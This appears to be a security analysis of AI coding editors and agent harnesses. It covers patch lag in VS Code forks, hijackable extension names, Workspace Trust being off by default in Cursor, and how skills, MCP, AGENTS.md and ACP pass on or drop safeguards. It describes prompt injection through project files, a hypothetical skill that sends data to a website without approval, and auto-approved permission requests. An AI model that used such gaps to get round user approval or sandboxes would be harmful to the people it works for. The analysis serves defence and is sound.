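Cursor can update its browser code separately from its VS Code base. In the early 2026 figures, its Chromium went from 138 to 142 while the base stayed at 1.105.1. The July move was apparently a change of plan, because a staff member had written in an undated reply in *Outdated VSCode version* that a new VS Code base was not in the near-term plans. Another had earlier said in *Are there any plans to upgrade Cursor's VSCode version in the future?* that the company updates VS Code and Electron periodically.

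The most recent figures come from a Cursor user's thread, *Please bump the underlying VS Code Extension API / Electron version*. In July 2026, the user's copy of Cursor contained Chromium 144, six major releases behind the Chromium 150 in the newest Electron. The gap was the same size in OX's first post.

The security gap may be much smaller now. Cursor's staff replied that they continuously backport upstream security fixes. They said they deliberately follow VS Code's Electron version so that Microsoft encounters new bugs first, and that VS Code was moving to Electron 42, not 43. Cursor had once jumped directly to Electron 42 and had to undo the change.

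This is a reasonable policy if the backports are complete, but the source code is closed, so outsiders can't easily check. A partial check would be to repeat OX's test with a flaw that Chromium's developers fixed after version 144. A crash in Cursor but not in current VS Code would show that Cursor's developers had missed that fix.

The other forks also differ in age:

| Fork | Date | VS Code base | Chromium |
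|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity 1.23.2 | Build of 16 April 2026 | 1.107.0 | 142 |
| Cursor | July 2026 | 1.128.0 | 144 |
| Devin Desktop | Update of 8 November 2026 | 1.141.2 | Probably 150 |

The Antigravity figures come from a user's bug report, *"Agent Non-Workspace File Access" needed for the agent to work* (2026). The release notes from Devin (2026) list Electron 43.8.3 and mention Chromium security fixes but don't give the Chromium version. Electron 43 came with Chromium 150 in July. The rows are from different months, so they can't be used to rank the forks. Still, Devin Desktop's update shows that a commercial fork can keep fairly close to upstream, even though Windsurf was once as far behind as Cursor.

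### A missing extension store

Some of VS Code's protection comes from Microsoft's extension marketplace, not the editor's source code. Users install extensions from it to add functions such as support for a new programming language. An extension can run with the user's full access to the computer, so it matters who can publish under its name. Microsoft's terms bar other companies' products from using the marketplace, so the forks use Open VSX, a registry run by the non-profit Eclipse Foundation.

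The forks' developers replaced Microsoft's extension store with Open VSX but kept VS Code's built-in list of recommended extensions. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* describes the resulting security problem. The editor recommended Microsoft's Azure Pipelines extension when a user opened a file named "azure-pipelines.yaml", for example, and a PostgreSQL extension when the user's computer had that database program. The recommended names led to the intended extensions in Microsoft's store, but some had no owner on Open VSX, so anyone could have registered them and uploaded malware.

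Koi, which sells protection against malicious extensions, registered six of the names and uploaded empty extensions that had no icon and were described as placeholders. More than 1,000 developers installed them anyway, and over 500 of those developers installed the PostgreSQL one. The experiment shows that people act on these recommendations, but it doesn't measure how many would have installed a convincing fake.

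The makers of the editors responded very differently:

| Editor | Koi's report | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 24 November 2025 | Fixed on 1 December 2025 |
| Antigravity | 23 November 2025 | Partly fixed on 26 December 2025; marked as fixed on 1 January 2026 |
| Windsurf | 24 November 2025 | No reply by the time Koi published |
| Trae | None in Koi's timeline | None in Koi's timeline |

Cursor took seven days to fix the flaw Koi reported, and Google took 39. Google's staff twice closed the report and declined to fix the flaw, but changed their position after Koi explained that an attacker needed no access to anyone else's account. Google's partial fix removed 13 extensions from the list, and Koi then pointed out others that remained. The Hacker News (2026) also names Trae among the affected editors.

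The list was harmless in VS Code, so Microsoft had no reason to change it. The fork's developers had to discover for themselves that it depended on a service they had replaced. Patch lag is the wrong measure for this problem because there was no upstream fix to wait for.

Koi and the Eclipse Foundation secured the remaining names on the forks' lists. In early 2026, the foundation also announced that it would check new extensions for imitated names, exposed passwords and known malicious code before publication. It planned to introduce the checks in stages, starting by only monitoring uploads.

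These checks did not solve the problem. In the summer of 2026, Pluto Security, another security vendor, found 150 extensions on Open VSX that people had uploaded under the names of popular extensions from Microsoft's store without owning those names. Most of the uploaders' accounts had appeared within days of each other. None of the extensions contained malicious code at the time, but many would start every time the editor opened, and the uploaders could have added malicious code in a later update.

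The danger came from another convenience feature, which offers to import people's extensions when they switch from VS Code to a fork. Pluto found that the forks it tested read the extensions' names and downloaded whatever Open VSX had under those names, though users may expect the import to copy the files already on their disk.

To test this, Pluto registered the unclaimed name of a real extension and uploaded a harmless stand-in. Cursor imported the stand-in without a warning, and Open VSX recorded 288 downloads within six days. Devin Desktop also imported extensions silently. Kiro, a coding editor from Amazon, showed a prompt to confirm that the user trusted the publisher, but the prompt displayed the familiar name instead of the account that had uploaded the file. A warning on the Open VSX website identified that account, but people who install extensions from inside the editor would not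 see it.

Open VSX removed the 150 extensions after Pluto's report. Pluto was still waiting for answers from the editors' makers when it published. By November 2026, Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* described two controls that could help. Companies can make Cursor wait a set number of hours before installing a newly published version, and they can require signature checks. The delay gives the registry time to find a malicious upload, but it protects only people whose company has set it up.

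### Workspace Trust: present but switched off

A project folder can include settings that make the editor run a program as soon as someone opens the folder. This is useful in one's own projects, but a stranger could use it to run a harmful program. VS Code has a safeguard called Workspace Trust, which opens a new folder in a restricted mode and does not run its automatic tasks until the user confirms that they trust the folder.

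Cursor's developers kept the code for VS Code's Workspace Trust but switched it off by default. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (September 2025) showed that a harmful project could therefore run commands on a user's computer as soon as the user opened it in Cursor, with no prompt. VS Code with Workspace Trust enabled blocked the same project until the user granted trust.

Oasis also sells security products, but Cursor did not dispute its description of the default. According to Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025), the company replied that users could enable Workspace Trust and promised to publish guidance, but did not mention changing the default. A user had already raised the issue on GitHub in November 2023, according to Imperva's *Cursor's Magic Comes with a Catch*, and a maintainer had answered that people could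 turn the feature on.

The default then stayed the same for at least another year. Cursor's documentation from October 2025 and a copy of its *Agent Security* page from 8 September 2026 both state that Workspace Trust is off unless the user enables it. The company's November 2026 advice to businesses recommends enforcing Workspace Trust centrally but doesn't state the default. On this evidence, the setting remained off for almost three years after the GitHub complaint.

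Cursor's documentation explains that restricted mode disables the AI features, which are why most people use Cursor. The company therefore recommends a basic text editor for projects that a user doesn't trust.

The argument explains why people would rarely stay in restricted mode, but it is a weaker reason to remove the question. A user who trusts a folder can answer once and then use every AI feature. Answering takes a few seconds per project, and the question gives a user who has just downloaded a stranger's code a chance to stop. But many users would probably click "trust" out of habit, in which case turning on the prompt would protect fewer people than Oasis's test suggests.

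Cursor's command-line agent does ask users whether they trust a new folder. In *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*, a user complains about having to answer every time. So the company has accepted this inconvenience in one product and avoided it in another. Zed, an editor that is not a VS Code fork, added a similar safeguard in December 2025. Zed says its restricted mode ignores a new project's settings and does not start MCP servers specified in them.

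Cursor's other safeguards do not close this gap. By default, its agent needs the user's approval to run terminal commands. But in Oasis's test, the editor itself ran the project's task before the agent had proposed anything, so the approval requirement did not apply.

By the four conditions for survival, Workspace Trust is present in Cursor and fails on the default.

### Forks of coding agents

The studies by OX, Koi and Oasis concern editors, so their results do not directly apply to Qwen Code, Roo Code and Kilo Code. Qwen Code runs in a terminal and has no Electron window to keep up to date. Roo Code began as an extension that runs inside an editor. Its users get browser fixes from the editor's maker, so anyone running it in Cursor has to wait for Cursor's update, even if Microsoft has already fixed VS Code.

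Safeguards that control what the agent loads and runs are the most likely to differ. Gemini CLI, the upstream of Qwen Code, has its own trust prompt. According to its *Trusted Folders* documentation, the tool can ask the user to approve a folder before it loads any settings from that project, but this feature is off by default.

A fork that kept this default would lose no protection, whereas Cursor's developers chose a weaker default than upstream's. A fair comparison of Qwen Code with Gemini CLI must use releases from the same period, because a change to either default would alter the result.

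Forks of forks add another delay. Kilo Code started from Roo Code, which had started from Cline. Suppose Cline's developers fix a flaw on 1 March, Roo Code's developers adopt the fix on 11 March, and Kilo Code's developers merge it from Roo Code on 31 March. Measured from Cline's fix, Roo Code's patch lag is 10 days and Kilo Code's is 30 days, which includes the 10 days before Roo Code had the fix. Kilo Code's developers could have copied the fix directly from Cline, but only if they were following both projects and the affected code was still similar in Cline and Kilo Code.

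Open forks make this delay easier to measure. If the developers copied the fix from upstream, anyone can find its date in the fork's history, whereas Cursor's builds gave only a range. If they wrote their own fix, a reader has to compare the code itself, because the flaw may be gone even if upstream's exact change is missing.

The original project may also stop publishing the code that a fork depends on. This could happen to Qwen Code because of Google's move to a closed successor of Gemini CLI. Qwen Code's developers could not copy fixes that Google made only in the closed product, so they would have to find and repair those flaws themselves.

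### Protections that forks have added

A fork can also be safer than its upstream in some respects. The VS Code source that Cursor's developers started from had no coding agent, so they had to build both the agent and its safeguards. *Agent Sandboxing*, a post on Cursor's forum, describes a safeguard added in Cursor 2.0 in October 2025. On macOS, the agent's commands run in a sandbox built on Seatbelt, which is part of the operating system. Sandboxed commands can read the user's files, except those the user has told Cursor to ignore, but they can write only to the open project and a temporary folder, and they have no network access.

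Cursor's developers introduced the sandbox partly to reduce approval prompts. Users who prefer to judge each action themselves can choose a setting that requires approval every time.

The post describes limits only on the agent's commands. The sandbox presumably doesn't confine a task that a project's settings start when the folder opens, because the agent didn't start it. A Cursor user with the default settings who opens a harmful project could therefore lose data to a program that the editor started, even if the agent is well confined.

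## Reimplementing a rival's features

Developers who can't or don't want to fork a rival's product can write their own version of a feature. Claude Code is closed source, yet by July 2026 several competitors had features that closely resembled its own. A reimplementation contains none of the original code, so its developers have to rebuild every safeguard, and their version may look like the original but offer less protection.

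### How a team rebuilds a feature

Deferred tool loading is a good example because three teams have built it in different ways. Describing every tool in the prompt uses up context before any work starts, so Claude Code's initial prompt describes only a core set and a tool for finding the others by keyword. Barbaste and colleagues estimate that this shortens the initial prompt by about 40%.

Codex has a similar search tool, which by default covers the tools connected through MCP. It ranks them with BM25, a standard formula that scores a text by how often it contains the search words and gives rare words more weight. Hermes switches to deferred loading only when descriptions of MCP and plugin tools would fill more than 10% of the context. It then replaces them with three general tools for finding, describing and calling the others.

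A team that wants to rebuild a rival's feature can learn about it from several places, most obviously the vendor's documentation. The documentation has to give exact names and formats for anything users are meant to customise, so features such as hooks are easy to rebuild from it.

Developers can also use the product and watch what it does. Claude Code saves each session as a text file on the user's computer, so anyone can run a task and read the file. Developers can also inspect the requests that a program sends from their own machine. Pi's requests use the same headers, opening prompt words and capitalisation of tool names as Claude Code's, so that users can connect Pi through their Anthropic subscription.

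Open-source coding tools sometimes credit the rivals whose features they reimplement. For example, when a model edits a file, it often misquotes the text it wants to replace, perhaps by leaving out a space. OpenCode tries nine increasingly tolerant ways of finding the intended passage, and comments in its source code credit Cline and Gemini CLI for the approach. Hermes also uses a series of nine strategies, written in a different programming language, and a comment in its code credits OpenCode as the inspiration.

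A coding agent can write the port. The developers give it the documentation, any open code they may use and a set of tests, and it works until the tests pass. Sometimes the agent needs only instructions. ice-ice-bear (2026) describes a community skill that lets Codex CLI users choose one of their Claude Code sessions from a menu and import it. The skill is a single Markdown file with almost no code, and Codex follows its instructions to do the import.

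An agent porting a feature may leave out safeguards that no test covers. Omnigent, a Databricks program that runs other companies' harnesses, has a test suite that checks tool calls, interruptions and whether a harness respects a refusal. A team that tested only whether its port completed tasks could easily miss that refusals no longer worked.

Small reimplementations take little work. Pi's repository includes 78 example extensions that reproduce built-in features of other harnesses, most of them between 1 and 16 kilobytes. One, about 80 lines long, requires confirmation before dangerous commands such as "rm -rf", which deletes whole folders. The approval module in Hermes has 3,200 lines, some of which recognise dangerous commands in disguised spellings. Both could appear in a feature list as "asks before dangerous commands".

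### What changed between April and July 2026

Barbaste and colleagues examined eight harnesses for an April 2026 edition of their study and compared them with the July versions. They added Hermes, Pi and OpenCode in July. Their summary of how features spread needs one more column, for the harnesses that were in both editions:

| Feature | April count | July count | New adopters among the original eight |
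|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred tool loading | One: Claude Code | Three: Claude Code, Codex, Hermes | Codex |
| Read-only plan mode | Two of the four model vendors' tools | All four | Two, apparently including Codex |
| Checkpoints | One: Mistral Vibe | Three: Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Hermes | None |
| Approval reviewer | One: Claude Code | Two: Claude Code, Codex | Codex |

In plan mode, the agent can read the project but can't change it until the user approves a plan. Checkpoints are saved states of the project that the user can return to.

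The checkpoint count rose from one to three only because the study added two harnesses that had checkpoints. Either harness may already have had them in April, before Barbaste and colleagues began studying it. The same is true of Hermes in the first row.

Two of Codex's apparent additions also seem to be older than the April edition. *Codex CLI in 2026* (Vaughan, 27 March 2026) already lists Smart Approvals, which appears to be the approval reviewer, and Codex's commit history has an entry called "enable plan mode" from about the end of January. Part of the difference between the editions therefore probably reflects better observation. Barbaste and colleagues acknowledge this in general terms and correct several of their April findings, including one about OpenHands. They had reported that every prompt mentioning git instructed the model not to commit changes on its own, but OpenHands's prompt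 already included instructions for making commits.

The comparison is weakest for Claude Code because the July edition still uses source code exposed in March. It can't show what Anthropic's developers changed, or copied from others, after that.

Harnesses counted as having the same feature can protect users differently. Mistral Vibe saves a checkpoint for each user message and can restore the files. OpenCode saves checkpoints at several points within each of the agent's steps. Pi, which the study doesn't count among the three harnesses with this feature, lets users return to an earlier point in the conversation but doesn't restore files, so going back won't recover a folder the agent deleted.

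Plan modes vary in a similar way. In Gemini CLI, the model sees all the tools, but the software lets it call only those that read. Barbaste and colleagues describe Codex's version as a preset that changes the model, its reasoning effort and its instructions. They call it read-only, but their description doesn't establish how much that limit depends on the model following its instructions.

Some tools dropped shared rules during the same three months. Mistral Vibe's developers deleted the rule against committing without permission and now tell the model how to commit. The prompts for Codex's newest models no longer contain the rule either. Barbaste and colleagues suggest that such policies are moving from prompts into settings, but by July the related Codex setting was no longer in use. Claude Code, OpenCode and Hermes still have the rule. No prompt in the study allows an agent to push changes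 to a shared repository on its own.

### Telling imitation from independent invention

Two teams can build the same feature because they have the same problem. Six harnesses include a very similarly worded instruction telling the model not to do more than the user asked, and Barbaste and colleagues treat these as written independently. Models from different companies tend to make this mistake, so each team had a reason to write such a rule. Teams can also build the same feature because they followed the same published advice. Anthropic has recommended many of the designs found in these harnesses, and Barbaste and colleagues leave open whether Anthropic's rivals followed that advice or arrived at the designs themselves.

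Matching details that could easily have been different are better evidence of copying. Codex's hooks use nine of Claude Code's event names, including PreToolUse, UserPromptSubmit and SubagentStop. If each name had just one equally good alternative and the developers chose independently, all nine would match by chance once in 512 (2⁹) cases. The choices aren't independent, since someone who picks PreToolUse will probably also pick PostToolUse. But there are many more than two ways to name an event, so coincidence is very unlikely.

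Mistral Vibe's "before_tool" and "after_tool" hooks do much the same job as Claude Code's hooks, but their names are not evidence that the developers copied them.

Anthropic may also have copied a feature from Codex. Barbaste and colleagues found that one Codex event, PostCompact, was missing from the March source of Claude Code. The name refers to compaction, in which a harness shortens a long conversation. In July, Vaughan's *The /import Expansion in v0.145* (2026) listed PostCompact among Claude Code's events. If the list is correct, Anthropic added the event after March.

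OpenHands's plugin loader looks for a folder called ".claude-plugin", almost certainly so that it can accept plugins made for Claude Code.

An acknowledgement in the source code is the clearest evidence. Comments in Hermes credit four other projects:

- OpenCode for the method of matching edits
- Codex for its model-based approvals
- OpenClaw for the prompt given to an agent that directs other agents
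- Goose, an open-source harness originally from the payments company Block, for hints about the project's context

These comments show where the ideas came from, but not whether the versions work equally well. A missing credit doesn't prove that a feature was developed independently, because developers don't have to record what inspired them.

Without a credit or a distinctive detail, even people who have read the code can be unsure whether a tool copied a feature from a rival. Claude Code and OpenHands both separate the fixed part of the prompt from the part that changes, so that the model's provider can reuse earlier processing of the fixed part. Barbaste and colleagues describe OpenHands's design as independent in one chapter and as adopted from Claude Code in another. Separate code doesn't show that the idea was independent, since a team can take an idea from a rival and write every line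 itself.

Sometimes a harness includes the wording of a rule but no code to enforce it. According to the description of OpenCode's editing tool, an edit will fail if the model hasn't read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that tracks which files the model has read. They don't trace the warning to another product, but a developer who rebuilt a rival's tool from its prompts could make the same mistake. The safeguard would seem to be present but would work only when the model followed the written rule.

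### Codex's importer and a user's deny rules

Copying features makes it easier for users to switch products, but their sessions and settings are still in the old product's files. OpenAI built an importer to move them from Claude Code to Codex. It finds Claude Code's saved session files, converts them to Codex's format and records what it has imported. It also converts instruction files and settings.

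The importer developed over several releases in 2026:

- It first appeared in versions 0.128.0 to 0.130.0, according to Vaughan (2026), in *The Codex CLI Agent Migration System*. In 0.128.0, the offer to import sessions appeared only if a feature flag was on and the user was going through the steps for trusting a project. The community skill described by ice-ice-bear was a way around this.
- Version 0.140.0 added an "/import" command. Classmethod's *I tried importing Claude Code's settings and chat history using /import* explains that it replaced an automatic process at start-up, so users now begin the import themselves.
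- Version 0.145.0, released on 21 July, could also import from Cursor, according to AgentPedia (2026).

For safety, it matters whether the importer also moves the user's deny rules, which forbid the agent to take certain actions. OpenAI's *Import to Codex* lists ten kinds of item, including settings, hooks, skills and chat sessions from the last 30 days, but not permission rules. The importer converts Claude Code's settings file into a Codex settings file, but the page doesn't specify which settings it converts. The page advises users to review "tool restrictions or permissions in imported skills and agents", which doesn't clearly cover a user's general rules.

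Other descriptions suggest that deny rules don't transfer. Vaughan writes that the importer mainly converts environment variables and the setting that turns the sandbox on, and that users have to transfer other settings by hand. An earlier page, OpenAI's *Migrate to Codex*, says Codex can open a new conversation that uses the "migrate-to-codex" skill to handle leftover items. A copy of that skill, Moltchat Agent Commons' *migrate-to-codex skill (openai/skills)*, tells the agent to build the new settings from Claude Code's model choice, sandbox settings and MCP servers. That instruction doesn't mention deny rules either.

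Suppose a user has forbidden Claude Code to run "git push", which uploads changes to a shared repository. To be safe, the user should assume that the rule has not reached Codex and add it there:

`prefix_rule(pattern=["git", "push"], decision="forbidden")`

Codex thus supports such rules, even if the importer doesn't add them. Without the rule, Codex might still ask for approval or use its sandbox to block the upload, depending on the user's settings. But those protections are weaker than a ban, since the user could approve the command by mistake.

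Importing can also drop safeguards written as hooks. Vaughan reports that the importer converts ordinary command hooks but skips background hooks and conditional groups. A company that uses a conditional hook to block changes to its payment code, for example, would have to rebuild it in Codex. OpenAI warns that even the imported hooks may behave differently.

Hermes can import settings from Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. According to Nous Research's *Import from Other Agents*, it adds the user's lists of allowed and denied command patterns to those already in Hermes, and shows the whole plan before changing anything. The permission rules carry over, though a pattern may not match exactly the same commands in Hermes as in the original tool. Users can test this by denying a harmless command in the original tool, importing their settings and asking Hermes to run it.

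### How long copying takes

Adoption lag can be calculated from two release dates:

adoption lag = release date in the copying product − release date in the original

To measure how long a rival took to reimplement a feature, researchers need the right release date for each product, which can be hard to find. Release notes are the best source, but a feature may first appear as an experiment or with only some of its functions. If only one date is uncertain, researchers can still calculate a minimum or a range for the delay.

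Codex introduced experimental hooks at least 152 days after Claude Code had hooks. Claude Fast, a website that lists Claude Code releases, dates Claude Code's plugin system to 9 October 2025. Those plugins could include hooks, so Claude Code had hooks by then. GitClear's *Codex* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's release notes, dates Codex's experimental hooks to 10 March 2026.

| Feature and copying product | Release in Claude Code | Release in the copying product | Adoption lag |
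|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks in Codex | By 9 October 2025 | 10 March 2026, as an experiment | At least 152 days |
| Hooks in Mistral Vibe | By 9 October 2025 | Between the April and July 2026 snapshots | At least 174 days |
| Plugins in Codex | 9 October 2025 | Between 27 March and 30 April 2026 | 169 to 203 days |

The range for plugins assumes that Vaughan was right to call Codex's plugin system "upcoming" on 27 March. The range's later limit comes from Barbaste and colleagues, who found a plugin manager in their April snapshot. The minimum for Mistral Vibe runs to 1 April and assumes that the April edition didn't omit hooks that Vibe already had.

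A safeguard can take longer to reach a competitor than the feature it belongs to. Codex's first hooks ran only when a session started or when the agent stopped. Neither could block a dangerous command before it ran, as a PreToolUse hook can. By 27 March, Codex had a hook that ran after a tool was used, and the July snapshot also contained PreToolUse. So users could have seen "hooks" in Codex's release notes in March and still been unable to rebuild a protection they had in Claude Code.

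Going by the April–July comparison, Codex added plan mode in April or later, but its developers had enabled the feature in the code by about the end of January. A lag calculated from the comparison could therefore be about two months too long, depending on when the change reached users. The comparison gives no lag for checkpoints, because none of the original eight harnesses added them and the study doesn't date the feature in the other three.

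### Does an exclusive feature last only weeks?

Barbaste and colleagues conclude that the half-life of a distinctive feature is "currently measurable in weeks", but their evidence doesn't establish such a figure. The half-life would be the time rivals take to copy half of the features that only one product had at the start.

If N₀ features are exclusive at the start and N are still exclusive after t days, and copying happens at a constant rate, the half-life h is:

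h = t × ln 2 / ln(N₀ / N)

The result depends on which features are included in N₀. By the study's own account, four features that were each in only one of the original eight harnesses in April had spread to another by July: deferred tool loading, approval reviewers, hooks, and a scheduler that determines which tools can safely run at the same time.

At least five others were still exclusive within that group:

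- Aider's ranked map of a project's code
- Gemini CLI's server for connecting agents from different vendors
- Gemini CLI's automatic choice of a model for each request
- Mistral Vibe's system for adding separate rules to the agent's loop
- Mistral Vibe's checkpoints

With N₀ = 9, N = 5 and t = 90 days, the half-life is about 106 days. But features that nobody copies attract less attention, so they are easy to leave out of the count. If ten were overlooked, N₀ would be 19, N would be 15, and the half-life would be about 264 days.

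Neither figure is a proper estimate. They come from a handful of features chosen after the fact, and two snapshots can't show whether copying happens at a constant rate. The calculation also relies on the April edition, which described hooks and approval reviewers as still exclusive to Claude Code, although Codex seems to have had both in March. Moving those two out of the period would lengthen the half-life again.

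The dated cases don't support a typical lag of a few weeks either. Codex and Mistral Vibe took at least five months to release hooks after Claude Code had them, and Codex took about as long to add plugins. Three cases are too few for an average, and some features may spread much faster. A better test would be to list every exclusive feature on a fixed date, before anyone knew which would spread, then check release notes each month to see which ones rivals had copied.

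## Shared formats and protocols

A published format can spread a capability without anyone copying code. Once a harness's developers add support for the format, their product can use anything other people make in it. For example, an MCP server that a database company writes for Claude Code users also works in Codex and Gemini CLI.

A shared format saves more work as the number of products grows. If m harnesses each need a separate connector for each of n services, developers have to write m × n connectors. With a shared format, each harness and each service needs one piece of code, so the total is m + n. For 8 harnesses and 100 services, that is 108 pieces of code instead of 800.

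Safeguards spread less evenly than features. A format specifies what one program sends to another, but it often doesn't specify what the receiving program must do before acting, such as asking the user for approval.

### What the four formats carry

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent. The harness requests a list of the server's tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the arguments it accepts. If a user asks about the weather in New York, the model can request "get_weather" with that city as the argument, and the harness forwards the request to the server.

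AGENTS.md is a text file in a project folder with instructions for any agent that works there, such as how to run the tests. Codex combines the AGENTS.md files it finds between the project's top folder and the current one.

A skill packages instructions for one kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms. At first the model's context contains only the skill's name and description, which take up about 100 tokens. The model loads the full instructions when a task seems to match, and opens scripts or reference files only if the task requires them.

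The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) connects an agent to the program the user works in, such as an editor. The editor sends the user's request through ACP and receives the agent's text and tool calls. Barbaste and colleagues found that developers had also begun using ACP to run one harness inside another. For example, OpenHands can use it to pass work to Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI.

### Who adopted them, and when

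InfoQ's *Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) dates MCP to late 2024 and AGENTS.md to the second half of 2025. Anthropic introduced skills on 16 October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. ACP, from Zed and Google, was in use by April 2026.

Most adoption dates below are the latest possible, because they come from lists of products that already supported a format on a certain day. The MCP list is in SD Times' *Linux Foundation forms Agentic AI Foundation* (9 December 2025). The skills list is Zenn's *List of AI agents and coding agents that support Agent Skills* (2026), which one user compiled. The July 2026 dates come from Barbaste and colleagues' reading of source code.

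| Format and publisher | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Open-source tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP (Anthropic) | ChatGPT, by 9 December 2025 | Gemini, by 9 December 2025 | Copilot and VS Code, by 9 December 2025 | OpenCode, OpenHands and Hermes, by July 2026 |
| AGENTS.md (OpenAI) | Its own format | Gemini CLI looked for GEMINI.md instead in July 2026 | No firm date | OpenCode and OpenHands, by July 2026 |
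| SKILL.md (Anthropic) | Codex, by 14 January 2026 | Gemini CLI, by 14 January 2026 | VS Code and GitHub Copilot, by 14 January 2026 | OpenCode, Goose, Cline and Roo Code, by 14 January 2026 |
| ACP (Zed and Google) | Codex, through a separate adapter, by July 2026 | Gemini CLI, by July 2026 | GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, by July 2026 | OpenCode, OpenHands and Hermes, by July 2026 |

Codex supported skills no more than 90 days after Anthropic introduced them, but took at least 152 days to support hooks. These two cases fit the idea that a published format spreads faster than a feature that rivals must rebuild. But skills are also easier to support. Pi, for example, loads them with the same tool it uses to read any other file.

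In July 2026, nine of the eleven harnesses in Barbaste and colleagues' study supported skills, eight supported MCP and six supported ACP. They conclude that skills have overtaken MCP, because in April six of the eight harnesses then studied supported skills and the same number supported MCP. Among those original eight, the two are still level. Skills moved ahead because the July edition added Pi, whose developers reject MCP and recommend ordinary command-line programs with written instructions.

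Two products that support the same format may also look for its files in different folders. Six of the nine harnesses look for skills in a common folder, ".agents/skills". Claude Code does not, although Anthropic published the format, so OpenCode's developers made OpenCode read Claude Code's folder as well.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

On 9 December 2025, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation to look after some of these projects. Anthropic contributed MCP, Block contributed Goose and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg and Cloudflare joined them as platinum members, according to DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*. The Agentic AI Foundation has since announced 97 more members.

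Rivals have less reason to avoid a format when its inventor no longer controls it alone. But each vendor still designs the permission prompts in its own product.

The founding contributions did not include SKILL.md or ACP. A day after the skills standard appeared, Willison (2025), a co-creator of the Django web framework, wrote that he wouldn't be surprised to see it move to the foundation. He liked how short the specification was but found it "quite heavily under-specified".

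### What the specifications require

Technical specifications commonly use MUST for a requirement and SHOULD for a recommendation, which developers may set aside if they have a reason. The July 2026 version of MCP, which the Agentic AI Foundation calls the biggest update since launch, uses both. Its rules for tools are in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). The rules for skills are in Agent Skills' *Specification*, and its *How to add skills support to your agent* gives developers further advice.

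| | MCP tools | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Clients distrust tool annotations unless they trust the server. Servers check inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean their outputs. | A name and a description |
| Recommended | A person can refuse any call. The client asks before sensitive operations, shows what it will send and keeps a log. | Developers "consider" loading a project's skills only if the user trusts the folder. |
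| Left to each product | The design of the user's controls | Approval of commands, sandboxing, signatures and support for pre-approved tools |

The rules for MCP tools only recommend user consent. An earlier overview from Model Context Protocol (2025) has stricter wording, saying that users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations", but this "must" is in lower case and appears in a list of principles. A developer whose harness calls tools without asking would be ignoring the advice, but could still claim to meet every capitalised requirement for tools.

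*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) says that MCP defines no normative security requirements. That is too strong for the July version of MCP, published a month later, which includes the requirements in the table.

An annotation is a label that a server's author attaches to a tool, for example to mark it as read-only. A malicious author could put that label on a tool that deletes files, so clients must not rely on the label. According to MCP Blog's *MCP tool annotations* (2026), clients should assume that a tool without annotations may change or destroy data and contact outside services.

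This cautious default is part of the format, so every product could adopt it. But most servers have no annotations, so a harness that followed the default strictly would have to treat nearly every tool as dangerous and keep asking the user for approval. The user would probably start approving out of habit. MCP Blog adds that the clients that read annotations use them in quite different ways.

Changes to a specification can improve security across many products. Akamai, which sells security services, reports that the new MCP version requires OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account, and removes older, weaker login methods. Akamai's Maxim Zavodchik told SecurityWeek that other critical protections now depend entirely on how developers implement them. The login rules don't cover a server that runs on the user's own computer and communicates through standard input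 and output. IntuitionLabs explains that such a server takes its credentials from the local environment.

The skills specification has far fewer protections. Its only permissions field, "allowed-tools", is an experimental list of tools that the skill may use without further approval. In products that support the field, a skill's author can use it to reduce the number of approval prompts the user sees.

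Some of the advice to developers also favours convenience, such as exempting skill folders from file-access prompts so that the model can read a skill's files without interruption. By convention, a project's skill replaces the user's skill of the same name. If a harness does this without checking whether the user trusts the project, a downloaded project could replace the user's "code-review" skill with a malicious one.

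Vendors also add their own fields to SKILL.md, and *Frontmatter Compatibility* warns that other products silently ignore them. In Pi, for example, an author can set a field that stops the model from starting a skill on its own, which would be sensible for a skill that publishes a website. In a product that doesn't support the field, the model could still start the skill whenever it seemed relevant.

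AGENTS.md is ordinary text that goes into the prompt, so protection against prompt injection depends on the harness. OpenHands marks text from a repository as untrusted before the model reads it, and Hermes scans these files for signs of injection. Pi loads them even from projects the user has not trusted, and its documentation treats injection through these files as something Pi cannot prevent.

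The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) lets a coding agent send permission requests to the editor or harness that runs it. If that program approves the requests automatically, the user may never see prompts that the agent would have shown when run on its own.

### One skill in two tools

Suppose a developer downloads a skill called "release-notes" into a project's ".agents/skills" folder, where both Gemini CLI and OpenCode will find it. The skill instructs the agent to run a script that summarises recent changes and sends the summary to a website. The developer keeps the default approval settings in both tools.

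| Step | Gemini CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| The model loads the skill's instructions | Asks the user | Loads them without asking |
| The agent runs the script | Asks the user | Runs it without asking |
| The script sends data to the website | Sends it, unless a sandbox policy blocks the address | Sends it, with no sandbox to block it |

Gemini CLI gives users two chances to stop a harmful skill, while OpenCode gives them none, even though the skill files are identical. Gemini CLI's second approval request may not help much, because the command contains only the script's name and the user would have to open the file to see what the script does.

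OpenCode asks before the agent reads a ".env" file, which often contains passwords, or works outside the project folder. It checks shell commands by analysing their text, so it would presumably miss a script that opened the ".env" file. Users can write stricter rules, and OpenCode's source code contains a newer permission system that refuses by default.

The skill's author may not notice the difference either. Someone who tested the skill only in Gemini CLI might leave out the instruction "ask before sending anything" because that tool had always shown a confirmation prompt.

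### Audits of skills and MCP servers

Anyone can publish a skill, and a harmful one could affect users of many products. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) analysed 31,132 skills from two marketplaces with a program that combined fixed rules and a language model, and reported that 26.1% had at least one vulnerability. The most common kinds could leak data (13.3% of skills) or give the skill more access than it should have (11.8%).

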